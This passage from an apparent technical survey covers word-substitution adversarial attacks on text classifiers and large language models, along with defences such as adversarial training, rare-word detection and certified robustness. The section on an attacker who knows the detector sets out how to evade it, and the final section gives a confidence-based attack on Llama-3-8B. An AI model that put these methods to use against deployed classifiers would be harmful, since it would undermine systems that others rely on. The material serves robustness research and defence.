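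But the sememe sets also contain more words that change the meaning, such as "popcorn" for "pie", and these would raise the success rate too. The number of candidates also can't fully explain the differences in success rate. On SNLI, the embeddings supply slightly more candidates than WordNet, but they succeeded less often against BERT (53.1% against 62.6%). This may be because the embedding attack drops candidates to which a language model assigns a low probability, which probably removes many rare words.

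The model also overestimates the noise for BERT. BERT was first trained on general text that contains many rare words, so its information about a word that appears four times in the film reviews doesn't come only from those reviews.

### How rare the replacements are

If attacks exploit noisy weights, their replacement words should be rare, and most are. Mozes and colleagues compared the natural logarithms of word counts in the training data. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDb reviews, the original words had a mean log frequency of 6.9 and their replacements had a mean of 4.4, which makes the replacements about twelve times rarer. A typical swap replaces "annoying" with "galling".

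Some replacements never occur in the training data, and these lower the average frequency. Without them, PWWS replacements still occur only about one-seventh as often as the original words on IMDb, but about half as often on SST-2. Replacements are rarer than the originals regularly enough that Mozes and colleagues built an attack detector based on the difference.

Hauser and colleagues found the same thing with medians. On AG-News, the words that PWWS replaced had a median of 889 occurrences in the training data, and their replacements had a median of 24. For BAE, the median fell from 617 to 4.

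They also checked which topic each word leans towards, meaning the topic in which it is relatively most frequent. Of the words that PWWS replaced in news items, 60% leaned towards the item's correct topic, compared with only 16% of the replacements. With four topics, the figure for words with no particular leaning would be about 25%. The attack is picking words that lean towards a wrong topic, as an attack on a classifier that adds up log-odds would. Much of this leaning could be chance, though, with a median of 24 occurrences across the four topics.

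### Random swaps as a control

Mozes and colleagues ran two simpler attacks that can help test whether rare words confuse the classifier. Both replace randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet. One picks a synonym at random, while the other picks the synonym that most harms the classifier's prediction. The table shows the results on IMDb, where RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 93.4%.

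| Attack | Log frequency, original to replacement | Times rarer | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 7.6 to 3.4 | 67 | 87.3% |
| Random word, worst synonym | 7.6 to 3.6 | 55 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | 6.9 to 4.4 | 12 | 41.0% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 to 3.7 | 16 | 47.7% |

The random swaps introduced the rarest words but did by far the least harm, so rarity can't be the whole cause of the errors. Almost any swap from a thesaurus introduces a rarer word, because writers mostly use the common word and a thesaurus also lists the uncommon ones.

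The attacks in the first two rows both choose positions at random, and their replacements are about equally rare, so nearly all of the 46-point difference must come from how the synonym is chosen. On SST-2 the two attacks match exactly in mean frequency (5.4 to 2.1), but accuracy was 87.2% with random synonyms and 68.9% with the worst ones.

Random swaps do less harm than PWWS on IMDb even when they change more words. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, random swaps changed 22.0% of the words against a convolutional network and 17.8% against a BiLSTM, while PWWS changed less than 4% against either and did far more damage. Later experiments by Mozes and colleagues leave open the possibility that PWWS does more harm because it changes more words, since they let both random-position attacks change up to 20% of the words and set no limit for PWWS.

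Rare words have some effect of their own, which seems to depend on the model. In tests by Mozes and colleagues on IMDb, random swaps lowered RoBERTa's score by 6 points, a convolutional network's by 13 and an LSTM's by 18. RoBERTa's smaller drop would be expected if general pretraining had taught it more about uncommon words.

The control refutes the idea that rare words are harmful in themselves, but it doesn't rule out the noise model, which also predicts that random synonyms have little effect and chosen ones have a large effect. Testing that model would require an attack with a free choice among common words. Mozes and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by allowing only replacements as frequent as the original word. The attacks became much weaker, but they also had fewer candidates, and the noise model predicts that this alone would weaken them.

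One attack in the study by Hauser and colleagues comes close to the missing experiment. On Yelp reviews, the words BERT-Attack replaced had a median of 4,521 occurrences, and their replacements had a median of 3,398. The attack succeeded 93% of the time, which noise in rare words can't explain because the replacements were common too. But BERT-Attack chooses from words that fit the gap, whether or not they are synonyms, and people accepted only 7% of its swaps as preserving the meaning. Many of the common words it chose are probably associated with the wrong label because they mean something different.

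### Pairs of words

A common word can still be unusual in its context, so Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, counted sequences of words as well as single words. They scored each text by the average number of times its two-word sequences occur in the training data, and compared the scores before and after six attacks on three classifiers. The score fell in 93.5% of the successful attacks, compared with 91.3% for single words and 87.3% for three-word sequences.

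In one example, an attack changed "impressed" to "stunning" in a sentence about a film that even small children wouldn't like. "Stunning" is the more common word, occurring 22 times compared with 6 for "impressed". But "be impressed" occurred once and "impressed by" four times, while neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurred at all.

In the altered sentence "even very small children will be stunning by this tired retread", "stunning by" is rare because it is ungrammatical. "Highly urge" is rare because "urge" matches the wrong sense of "recommend". A fall in pair frequency may therefore reflect only a bad substitution, and it doesn't show that the classifier would have trouble with a rare but correct phrase.

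The 93.5% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because replacing words with random synonyms lowers the frequency of single words even more than PWWS does, and so presumably breaks up most common pairs too.

A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence. They made random substitutions in IMDb reviews to produce two versions of each, one with a lower frequency score and one with a higher score. A convolutional network did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but worse on the lower-frequency ones. Since nobody had searched for harmful words, unusual wording seems to do some damage by itself. It is less clear how much of this effect carries over to BERT, because random swaps lowered RoBERTa's performance by less than half as much as a convolutional network's.

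### What people do when they attack

People can attack a classifier without a thesaurus. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to make RoBERTa misclassify 170 IMDb reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they saw how the model's confidence had changed. The interface highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction.

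Participants succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews. When they could ignore meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 86%, so preserving the meaning makes the task much harder for people too. Other participants then rated the sentiment of the results, and only 58% of the successful reviews kept their original sentiment. Multiplying 48.8% by 58% gives a valid success rate of about 28%. The same calculation gives 92% for TextFooler and 82% for the sememe attack on the same reviews.

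Those high figures are partly due to the length of the reviews. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler changed this to "one of the neatest movies", the sememe attack to "one of the deepest", and a worker to "one of the simplest". RoBERTa labelled all three versions positive. The first two swaps reverse the opinion in that sentence, but raters still gave both reviews the lowest possible sentiment score, so the rest of the review must have made the writer's opinion obvious.

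The workers needed very few attempts. Their valid successes took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for TextAttack's version of the sememe attack. (The figure of 10.9 leaves out the queries behind the highlighting, which takes one per word, so the true cost was probably in the hundreds.)

The workers also chose different words. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed the attempts that kept the sentiment.

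| Attacker | Mean fall in log frequency | Times rarer | Mean distance between original and replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| Sememe attack | 2.4 | 11 | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 | 0.57 |

The distances are 1 minus the cosine similarity in counter-fitted embeddings, so closer synonyms have smaller distances. People used closer synonyms than every attack did except the genetic one, and their replacements were nearly as common as the originals, so RoBERTa can evidently fail on ordinary words.

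Within each attack, the successes didn't involve rarer words than the failures. Log frequency fell by 0.5 in people's successes and 0.6 in their failures, by 1.4 and 1.5 for the genetic attack, and by 1.9 and 2.0 for BAE. Success correlated modestly (0.26) with changing the words that mattered most to the model. People's successful replacements were also further from the originals than their unsuccessful ones (0.52 against 0.44), which suggests that small shifts in meaning helped.

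People's lower success rate is compatible with the noise model, since common words offer less noise to exploit. But people also tried far fewer versions than the algorithms did, so the comparison can't establish whether the noise model is correct.

### A diagnostic procedure

Four further tests can separate these explanations for why an attack worked. They should use only altered texts whose correct label has stayed the same. Otherwise, a substitute word associated with the wrong label may simply have changed the text's meaning.

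1. **Run a random-swap baseline.** Use the attack's own candidate sets and change the same number of words in each text. Run one version with random words and random candidates, and another with random words and the most damaging candidates. If the first already does most of the damage, the classifier has trouble with unusual wording in general. If only the second does, the damage comes from selection.
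2. **Match the candidates for frequency.** Keep only candidates whose training count is within, say, a factor of two of the original's. Then run the attack again with equally many candidates drawn at random from the full set. If three of 11 candidates pass the filter, the fair comparison is with a random three. A large difference between the two runs points to rare words.
3. **Recount the words in new data.** Calculate the log-odds of the successful replacements in the training data, then in similar texts that the classifier has never seen. If "muted" leans positive only in the training data, the attack found noise. If it leans positive in both, the attack found a surface cue.
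4. **Remove the suspected cue.** Rewrite texts so that the cue disappears and the correct answer stays the same, and measure how far the model's probabilities move.

The first test should include many random versions of each text, because an attack gets many tries. In the IMDb experiment, one round of random swaps made RoBERTa mislabel about 6.5% of the reviews it had originally labelled correctly. If every review had the same 6.5% chance of being mislabelled in each round, 20 independent rounds would cause at least one error on 74% of them. The real figure would be lower, since some reviews are easily mislabelled and others hardly ever are, but random swaps could still account for a good part of an attack's success.

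The fourth test is necessary because a model may ignore a cue that is present in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test. A language model proposes cues, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation", and writes each as a short program that can check any text for it. A cue is kept only if it goes with the same label in two separate parts of the training data. UNMASK then runs the classifier on texts that contain the cue but have a different correct label, to see whether it predicts the cue's label unusually often.

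GPT-4o edits texts to remove each surviving pattern, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their correct label. A pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses if removing it reliably lowers the probability the classifier gives to the associated label.

On MNLI, another inference dataset, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The patterns included negation in the hypothesis and words shared between premise and hypothesis. Neither model used one of the strongest patterns in the data, which combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of the associated label are ten times as high when this pattern is present.

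By contrast, BERT used none of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested for sentiment. They found words in SST-2 and IMDb that multiply the odds of a label by about five on average, and had enough examples to test five of these patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDb. Removing the words lowered the probability BERT gave the associated label by less than one percentage point on average.

They consider this the right outcome, because sentiment words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. It also fits the random-swap results. An edit that keeps the sentiment usually replaces a sentiment word with another one or something equivalent, and the new wording isn't chosen to mislead the classifier. BERT handles one such rewording well, but an attack searches through many to find the most damaging one.

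An edit that removes a cue also changes other things, and Ravuru and Srivastava often remove several cues at once, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of each cue. A simple control is to make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the text and leave the cue in place. For a single suspicious swap, such as "film" to "films", the tester can make the same change in a few hundred other reviews. If the probability moves the same way in most of them, the classifier has learned something about "films". If it moves only in the review from the attack, the error depends on that particular combination of words.

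## Protecting a classifier

A developer whose classifier fails a substitution test can retrain it on altered texts, screen incoming texts for attacks, or look for a certificate, which is a proof that no combination of words from stated candidate sets changes the classifier's answer. Retraining is the natural first step because it doesn't slow the finished classifier. Screening adds a little computation for each text, and certificates usually require the most.

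### Adding attack examples to the training data

The simplest method is to attack the classifier on its own training texts, add the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and train again. Zang and colleagues tried this with a BiLSTM on SST-2. They made 692 examples with each of three attacks, a tenth of the number in the training set. The table shows the change in each attack's success rate after retraining, in percentage points.

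| Attack on the retrained model | Success before | Embedding examples added | WordNet examples added | Sememe examples added | Sememe examples, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with genetic search | 67.7% | −2.60 | −0.60 | −3.53 | −5.10 |
| WordNet with greedy search | 73.3% | −2.67 | −3.50 | −3.13 | −3.53 |
| Sememes with swarm search | 93.8% | −1.07 | +0.03 | −2.93 | −4.33 |

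The sememe attack still succeeded about 91% of the time against a model trained on examples the attack had generated, and training on WordNet examples gave no protection against it. The attack can alter an average sentence in roughly a million ways, so adding one altered version of every tenth sentence to the training data covers almost none of them.

The model also learns mistakes from some of the added examples. Readers agreed with the original label for only 70.5% of the sememe attack's texts, so perhaps 200 of the 692 labels were doubtful. That may be why the hand-checked examples worked better, though a difference of 1.4 points is small for a test on 1,000 sentences.

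Adding altered texts to the training data works much better when the inputs are short. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that it raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 71% on SNLI, where the attacker can change only a short hypothesis. On IMDb, where the median review has 10³¹ altered versions with their candidate sets, it raised accuracy from 8% to only 35%.

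A more thorough approach generates new attack examples against the current model throughout training. Each example needs its own search, often with hundreds of queries, so training becomes very slow.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Mixing word vectors avoids the search. Suppose the candidate substitutes for "dull" are "boring", "tedious" and "muted". During training, the developer replaces the vector for "dull" with a weighted average, such as 50% "dull", 20% "boring", 10% "tedious" and 20% "muted". The classifier can process this average like any other vector, even though no word has it.

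Unlike words, the mixture weights can change by tiny amounts, so the developer can calculate which small change would hurt the classifier most. For each batch of texts, training starts from random mixture weights, shifts them several times towards the most damaging mixture, and adjusts the classifier to give the right label anyway.

Lu and colleagues compared this gradient-guided training with a version guided by frequency. Attacks tend to produce rare wording, so the frequency-guided version gives more weight to candidates that are rare or that form rare pairs with neighbouring words. It updates the counts during training, so a pair it has already covered is no longer treated as rare. They tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on IMDb against PWWS, TextFooler and local search.

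| IMDb accuracy | Ordinary training | Gradient-guided | Guided by single words | Guided by word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, average of all nine tests | 10.7% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| BERT under local search | 3.5% | 58.5% | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Convolutional network, unaltered reviews | 88.7% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| LSTM, unaltered reviews | 87.4% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT, unaltered reviews | 94.1% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 93.3% |

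Both kinds of guidance protect the classifier far more than 692 extra examples did. On AG-News, gradient guidance reached 86.1%, compared with 85.5% for word pairs and 59.1% for ordinary training. The clearest advantage of frequency guidance is that the two smaller models lose about one point on unaltered reviews instead of four or five.

It is less clear how much the guidance matters. Gradient-guided training also produced rarer wording, so the two methods may have much the same effect. Training with random weights would show how much of that effect comes from the mixtures alone. Sequences longer than two words make poor guides. Nearly every swap lowers the frequency of a four-word sequence, so the choice of swaps becomes close to random.

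The protection may also depend on the attacker using the substitutes that the model trained on. Lu and colleagues adapted an earlier mixture method and used one set of substitutes for all the defences they compared. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists that earlier method at 28.0% for BERT on IMDb under TextFooler's standard settings, which allow up to 50 neighbours per word. Lu and colleagues' gradient-guided BERT scored 65.0% under TextFooler. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the different sets of substitutes probably explain much of the gap.

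### Detecting rare words and replacing them

A developer who can't retrain the model can screen its inputs instead. Mozes and colleagues built a detector that tries to undo the attack by replacing rare words with common ones. It has four steps:

1. Mark every word whose log count in the training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe (six for IMDb, eight for SST-2), and pick the one that is most common in the training data.
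3. Replace the marked word if the chosen word is more common.
4. Classify the text before and after these replacements. If the probability of the label first predicted falls by more than a threshold γ, flag the text as an attack.

To set δ, they took the log counts of all replaceable words in the training data, tried every tenth percentile, and kept the value that best detected a simple attack on a separate set of texts. They set γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in that set.

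In the altered phrase about the romantic comedy, the detector marks "impertinent" and "odoriferous" as rare and replaces them with "smart" and "sweet", which happen to be the original words. The classifier then labels the text positive with 99.9% confidence. The probability of "negative" falls by 56 points, so the detector flags the text.

For comparison, Mozes and colleagues ran DISP, which uses two BERT-based models to find and repair altered words. DISP produced "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier labeled this text correctly, with 79.3% confidence, but DISP had not restored the original wording.

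On IMDb, PWWS had cut RoBERTa's accuracy to 41.0%, and classifying the repaired texts raised it to 75.4%. The detector caught 76.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2 it caught 65.6%, with a false alarm rate of 11.4%. The repair helped weaker models more, raising a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDb from 10.2% to 70.2%.

A false-alarm rate of 9.3% is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were successful PWWS attacks, the detector would flag about 76 of them along with 921 ordinary reviews, so only about one flagged review in 13 would be an attack. Stricter thresholds cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, the detector caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the altered IMDb reviews, depending on the attack and the rate.

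A developer who only needs the right label can skip the flagging and always use the answer for the repaired text. This reduces accuracy on unaltered texts only slightly. RoBERTa lost 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2, and the largest loss was 2.9 points, for an LSTM on SST-2. The method needs no retraining, and the classifier runs once per text, after a dictionary lookup.

### An attacker who knows the rule

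An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid words below its frequency threshold. This makes the attack harder but still possible, since people fooled RoBERTa with replacements almost as common as the original words.

The attacker can also include the repair in the search. Anyone with a large collection of film reviews can estimate the word counts, run the four steps on each altered text, and keep only the texts that still fool the classifier. If the service always classifies the repaired text, the attacker can skip this and use an ordinary greedy or local search to find texts that survive the repair, because the probabilities the service returns already take it into account.

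The repair may introduce errors. GloVe places some antonyms close together, so the detector could replace a rare word with a common one that means the opposite. An attacker could search for rare words that the repair changes in a harmful way.

The detection rates above were measured on attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. A developer should also test attacks designed to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, and report that result as the level of protection.

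### Interval bounds

Retraining and detection may both fail against a better search. A certificate covers every combination of the listed words, including those no search has tried, without checking each one individually.

Take a classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. A text has three words, and the scores of each word and its candidates fall in these ranges:

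| Word | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The lowest total an attacker can reach, by choosing the lowest-scoring option for every word, is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. This is still above zero, so no combination can change the label. With ten options for each word there are 1,000 combinations, but finding the three ranges requires computing only 30 scores.

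Jia and colleagues extend this to neural networks. For each word, they find the lowest and highest value of each vector coordinate among the word's candidates. These ranges form a box that contains all the candidate vectors. They then use the ranges to calculate the range of every value in the next layer, and continue layer by layer to the final output. If even the worst value in the output range gives the right label, the text has a certificate.

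The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose a word has two options, with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the next layer adds the coordinates. Both options give a total of 1. But the ranges allow each coordinate to be anything from 0 to 1, so the calculated total can be anything from 0 to 2. A text can therefore fail to get a certificate even though no attack on it exists.

To counter this, Jia and colleagues train the model to have narrow ranges. They minimise

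(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss under attack,

where κ sets the balance. They start with very small boxes and expand them to full size during training, and they let the model learn a transformation of the word vectors that makes the boxes fit the candidates more closely. These models kept 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDb and SNLI. That is 40 points better on IMDb than adding altered texts to the training data, but only 4 points better on SNLI.

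Interval training lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* reports that it cut a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDb reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a BiLSTM's from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, where the classifier sorts questions into ten topics, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%. Applying interval training to large models is a bigger problem. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

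### Randomised smoothing over synonyms

Randomised smoothing uses only the model's outputs, so the model's depth doesn't matter. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of the text, replacing each word with one chosen at random from a set of similar words. It then classifies every copy and returns the most common label.

Changing one word of the input changes only some of the random versions. Suppose the set for "dull" and the set for "muted" each contain 100 words and have 98 in common. Then 98% of the random draws for one word can be paired with identical draws for the other. The classifier's vote is the same within each of those pairs, so the swap can shift at most 2% of the votes.

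For a whole text, let qᵢ be the smallest such overlap between word i and any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change R words, the bound uses the R smallest overlaps, and no label's share of the votes can change by more than

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

The leading label could lose q of the vote and the runner-up could gain q, so the text is certified if the leading label is ahead by more than 2q. With three replaceable words whose overlaps are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.16 and the lead must exceed 32 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% meets that threshold, but a vote of 65% to 35% doesn't.

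Certifying longer texts requires almost perfect overlap. With 50 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.98 for each, q is 0.64, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough for a certificate. Ye and colleagues therefore build the sets from chains of synonyms. If "dull" is a synonym of "muted" and "muted" of "quiet", all three belong to the same group. When a group has fewer than K words, every word in it gets the whole group as its set, so the overlap is exactly 1. However, a long chain can link words with little in common.

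The choice of K shows the trade-off. These are results for a convolutional network on IMDb, where the attacker may change every word:

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Correct and certified | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

At K = 1,000, nearly every correct answer is certified, but the random versions lose so much of the original meaning that a third of the answers are wrong. With BERT and K = 100, 87.35% of the reviews were correctly classified and certified. On a harder task with Amazon reviews, a convolutional network reached only 24.9%, though interval training did worse, at 14.0%.

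These certificates are statistical because the method estimates the vote from a sample. Ye and colleagues use a test that can limit the chance of a false certificate to, for example, 1%. The method also has to run the classifier on every random version to produce one answer, whereas an ordinary answer takes a single run.

Later methods try to preserve more of the text's meaning. *Text-CRS* (2023) chooses close synonyms more often than distant ones, rather than treating all synonyms equally. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words, and shows that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82% as its robustness increases. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews, the highest rate in its comparison, but Ye and colleagues reported 87.35%. Certified accuracies from different papers are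 not comparable unless the candidate sets match.

### Limiting how sharply the model reacts

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization* (2025) aims to avoid both wide intervals and repeated votes by calculating a growth bound matrix M. Each entry Mᵢⱼ limits how fast output i can change when input coordinate j changes. If a swap moves each coordinate j by δⱼ, output i changes by at most the sum of Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| over all coordinates. For example, if the limits for two coordinates are 2 and 0.5, and a swap moves them by 0.1 and 0.4, the output changes by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so a score of 0.9 stays above zero.

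Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which pushes the model to react less sharply to changes in its input. On IMDb, a BiLSTM trained this way scored 89.6% on unaltered reviews, slightly more than with ordinary training. It scored 76.8% under PWWS, 77.8% under the genetic attack and 84.3% under the sememe attack. A round of training took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes when training with interval bounds.

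That is a very good trade, but the figures don't guarantee robustness. The paper describes 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but it is the share of texts that the sememe attack failed to break, and a stronger search with the same candidates might break more. The same applies to the result for BERT, which scored 90.6% under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% without protection. In that test, BERT supplied the word vectors to a smaller network, and the paper derives its bounds only for such smaller networks. A swap can also change BERT's vectors for the surrounding words. The method did less well with S4, a newer type of model that processes text in sequence, which scored between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks.

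A follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), also limits the model's curvature, meaning how quickly its sensitivity to one coordinate changes as the coordinates move. This matters when an attack combines swaps, because one swap can make the model more sensitive to the next. *S-GBT* adds a second term, for curvature, to the growth bound. The extra term can only make the certificate looser, because M already limits the model's sensitivity everywhere, so any benefit must come from training with the extra penalty.

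Bouri and colleagues report gains of up to 23.4 points over the earlier method, but the two sets of figures seem to be based on different kinds of samples. The new accuracy under attack covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the earlier paper describes a random sample of test texts. The new comparison reuses the earlier figures unchanged. Multiplying the new figures by the model's accuracy on unaltered texts puts both sets on roughly the same scale.

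| Model and data, under the sememe attack | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT × accuracy on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDb | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Convolutional network, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

On this reading, the new method is worse in all four cases, mainly because it lowers accuracy on unaltered texts. With the new method, the convolutional network classifies 63.3% of unaltered Yahoo! questions correctly, compared with 72.8% with the growth bound matrix.

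### Certificates for large models

Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it also works with a large model available only through a paid interface. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-3.5. A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance and drops the least important. The method then makes 1,000 versions by replacing random words with synonyms, turns each version into a vector, groups similar vectors, and keeps only the largest group. GPT-3.5 classifies the versions in that group, and the method returns the majority answer.

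The result is a radius, the number of words an attacker can change without changing the answer. It averaged 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in hidden words, averaged 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92, and took 6.8 times as long to make and process 1,000 versions.

The calculation depends on how often the random versions of a text leave out the attacker's words. Suppose a text has ten words, and each version keeps two of them and replaces the other eight. If the attacker changes one word, 80% of the versions leave it out, so the change should affect at most 20% of the votes. With two labels, the winning label then needs more than 70% of the votes to withstand the change. If the attacker changes two words, it needs about 88%.

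Wang and colleagues lower these thresholds by multiplying the affected share by a factor γ, the chance that the answer changes when a kept word is one the attacker changed. Nobody can measure γ for every possible attack, so the appendix to the longer version of the paper, *CluCERT* (2025), sets it equal to the winner's share of the votes. This assumes that the answer is roughly independent of which words are kept. In the ten-word example, it lowers the requirement for two changed words from 88% to about 80%, so a text with an 85% vote gets a radius of two instead of one. The appendix calls this "a practical certificate under the independence assumption".

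The proof has another gap, because it assumes that the altered text and the original produce the same random versions whenever none of the attacker's words are kept. That would hold if the replacements depended only on the kept words, but the method replaces a word with one of its synonyms, and "muted" has different synonyms from "dull". SAFER accounts for this by measuring the overlap between the two synonym sets, but *CluCERT* does not. In addition, its radius applies to the shortened text, and an attacker's swap might change which words the language model drops. The radii are therefore better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

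### When the list is too narrow or too wide

Even a valid certificate covers only the candidate words on its list. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% accuracy for SAFER with BERT on IMDb, but *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* reports 9.5% under TextFooler, slightly below unprotected BERT. One reason could be that SAFER's synonyms need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler accepts anything above 0.7. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was also unusually high in that test, at 93.5%, so the version tested may have used little smoothing. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words to future work. They suggest adding a marker for unknown words to every synonym set, but call the idea naive.

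Certification also requires the list of allowed swaps to stay fixed. In the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, each swap changes which further swaps the language model allows, so Jia and colleagues had to modify those rules before they could certify a classifier.

Adding more words closes these gaps, but the certificate then requires the model to ignore real differences in meaning. Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of large models with a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" changed the model's label from positive to mixed. The new label is defensible because "polite" is fainter praise, but a classifier certified against this swap would have to give both versions the same label.

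In natural language inference, a substitution list that is too wide can guarantee a wrong answer. If the list allows "ham" to replace "pie" in the hypothesis, a certified model must answer that a woman eating a pie is eating ham. That answer would count as correct in a measurement of accuracy under attack, since the test assumes that substitutions never change the correct label.

A developer can check for both problems with two small tests. The first is to attack the classifier with words from a source the defence did not use, such as HowNet if its word list came from embeddings. The second is to run the classifier on pairs of texts in which one word should change the label, such as "hardly memorable" and "just memorable", and count how often it still gives each text the correct label.

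## Running the test on a large language model

Most of the searches described so far need the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial large language models usually hide, so they work only on large models that the tester runs. Brucker's *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations* describes SCALA, a recent synonym attack. Its targets include fine-tuned large models, but it still needs the model's scores.

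Unlike a BERT classifier, a large language model can give different answers to the same text. How much the answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. At 0, the model picks the most likely next word every time and nearly always repeats its answer. At higher settings, it picks words partly by chance, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Free text is also harder to mark than a label. A model that solves a maths problem may write several paragraphs containing the answer, and the usual marking program takes the last number. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared such a program with human judgement on 400 responses. The program marked 6.6% of the correct answers as wrong, compared with 4.4% for a language model used as a judge. An attack that stops at the first answer marked wrong would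 count each of these mistakes as a success.

Finally, the test problems may have been in the model's training data. GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, has been public since 2021. If a model has partly memorised a problem, any change of wording can make it harder to recall, and the drop in accuracy then means the original score was too high. Hou and colleagues write new variants for each model to avoid this, but they compare the variants with the public originals, so the starting score can still be inflated.

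### Asking the model how sure it is

The attack by Formento and colleagues uses the model's stated confidence in place of probabilities. It prompts the model twice for each version of a text. The first prompt asks for the k best guesses at the answer, with repeats allowed. The researchers set k to 20 for sentiment (SST-2) and news topics (AG-News), and to 6 for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need some general knowledge. The second prompt lists the guesses and asks for a confidence in each: highest, high, medium, low or lowest.

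These words count as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every guess adds 1, plus the value of its confidence word, to the total α for the answer it names. One extra unit, α₀ = 1, belongs to no answer. With C possible answers, the score of answer c is

μ_c = α_c / (α₀ + α₁ + … + α_C).

This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. Here is an invented example for a question whose correct answer is "false":

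| Version | Guesses | α for "false" | α for "true" | Score of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 false (3 high, 2 medium), 1 true (low) | 23 | 3 | 23/27 = 0.85 |
| One swap | 4 false (medium), 2 true (medium) | 16 | 8 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Two swaps | 2 false (low), 4 true (medium) | 6 | 16 | 6/23 = 0.26 |

(The paper's description could also mean that each answer starts with a single 1 and gains only the confidence values. The scores would then be 0.83, 0.62 and 0.26, so it hardly matters.)

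The greedy search chooses up to five words at random, tries replacing each with its neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a swap if it lowers the score of the current answer. It rejects versions whose sentence similarity to the original is below 0.84.

In one run, Llama-3-8B classified a review that calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The score for "negative", the wrong answer, started at 0.13. Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised it to 0.33, but the model still answered "positive", so the progress was visible only in the score. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised the score to 0.78 and changed the answer to "negative".

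### Success rates and queries

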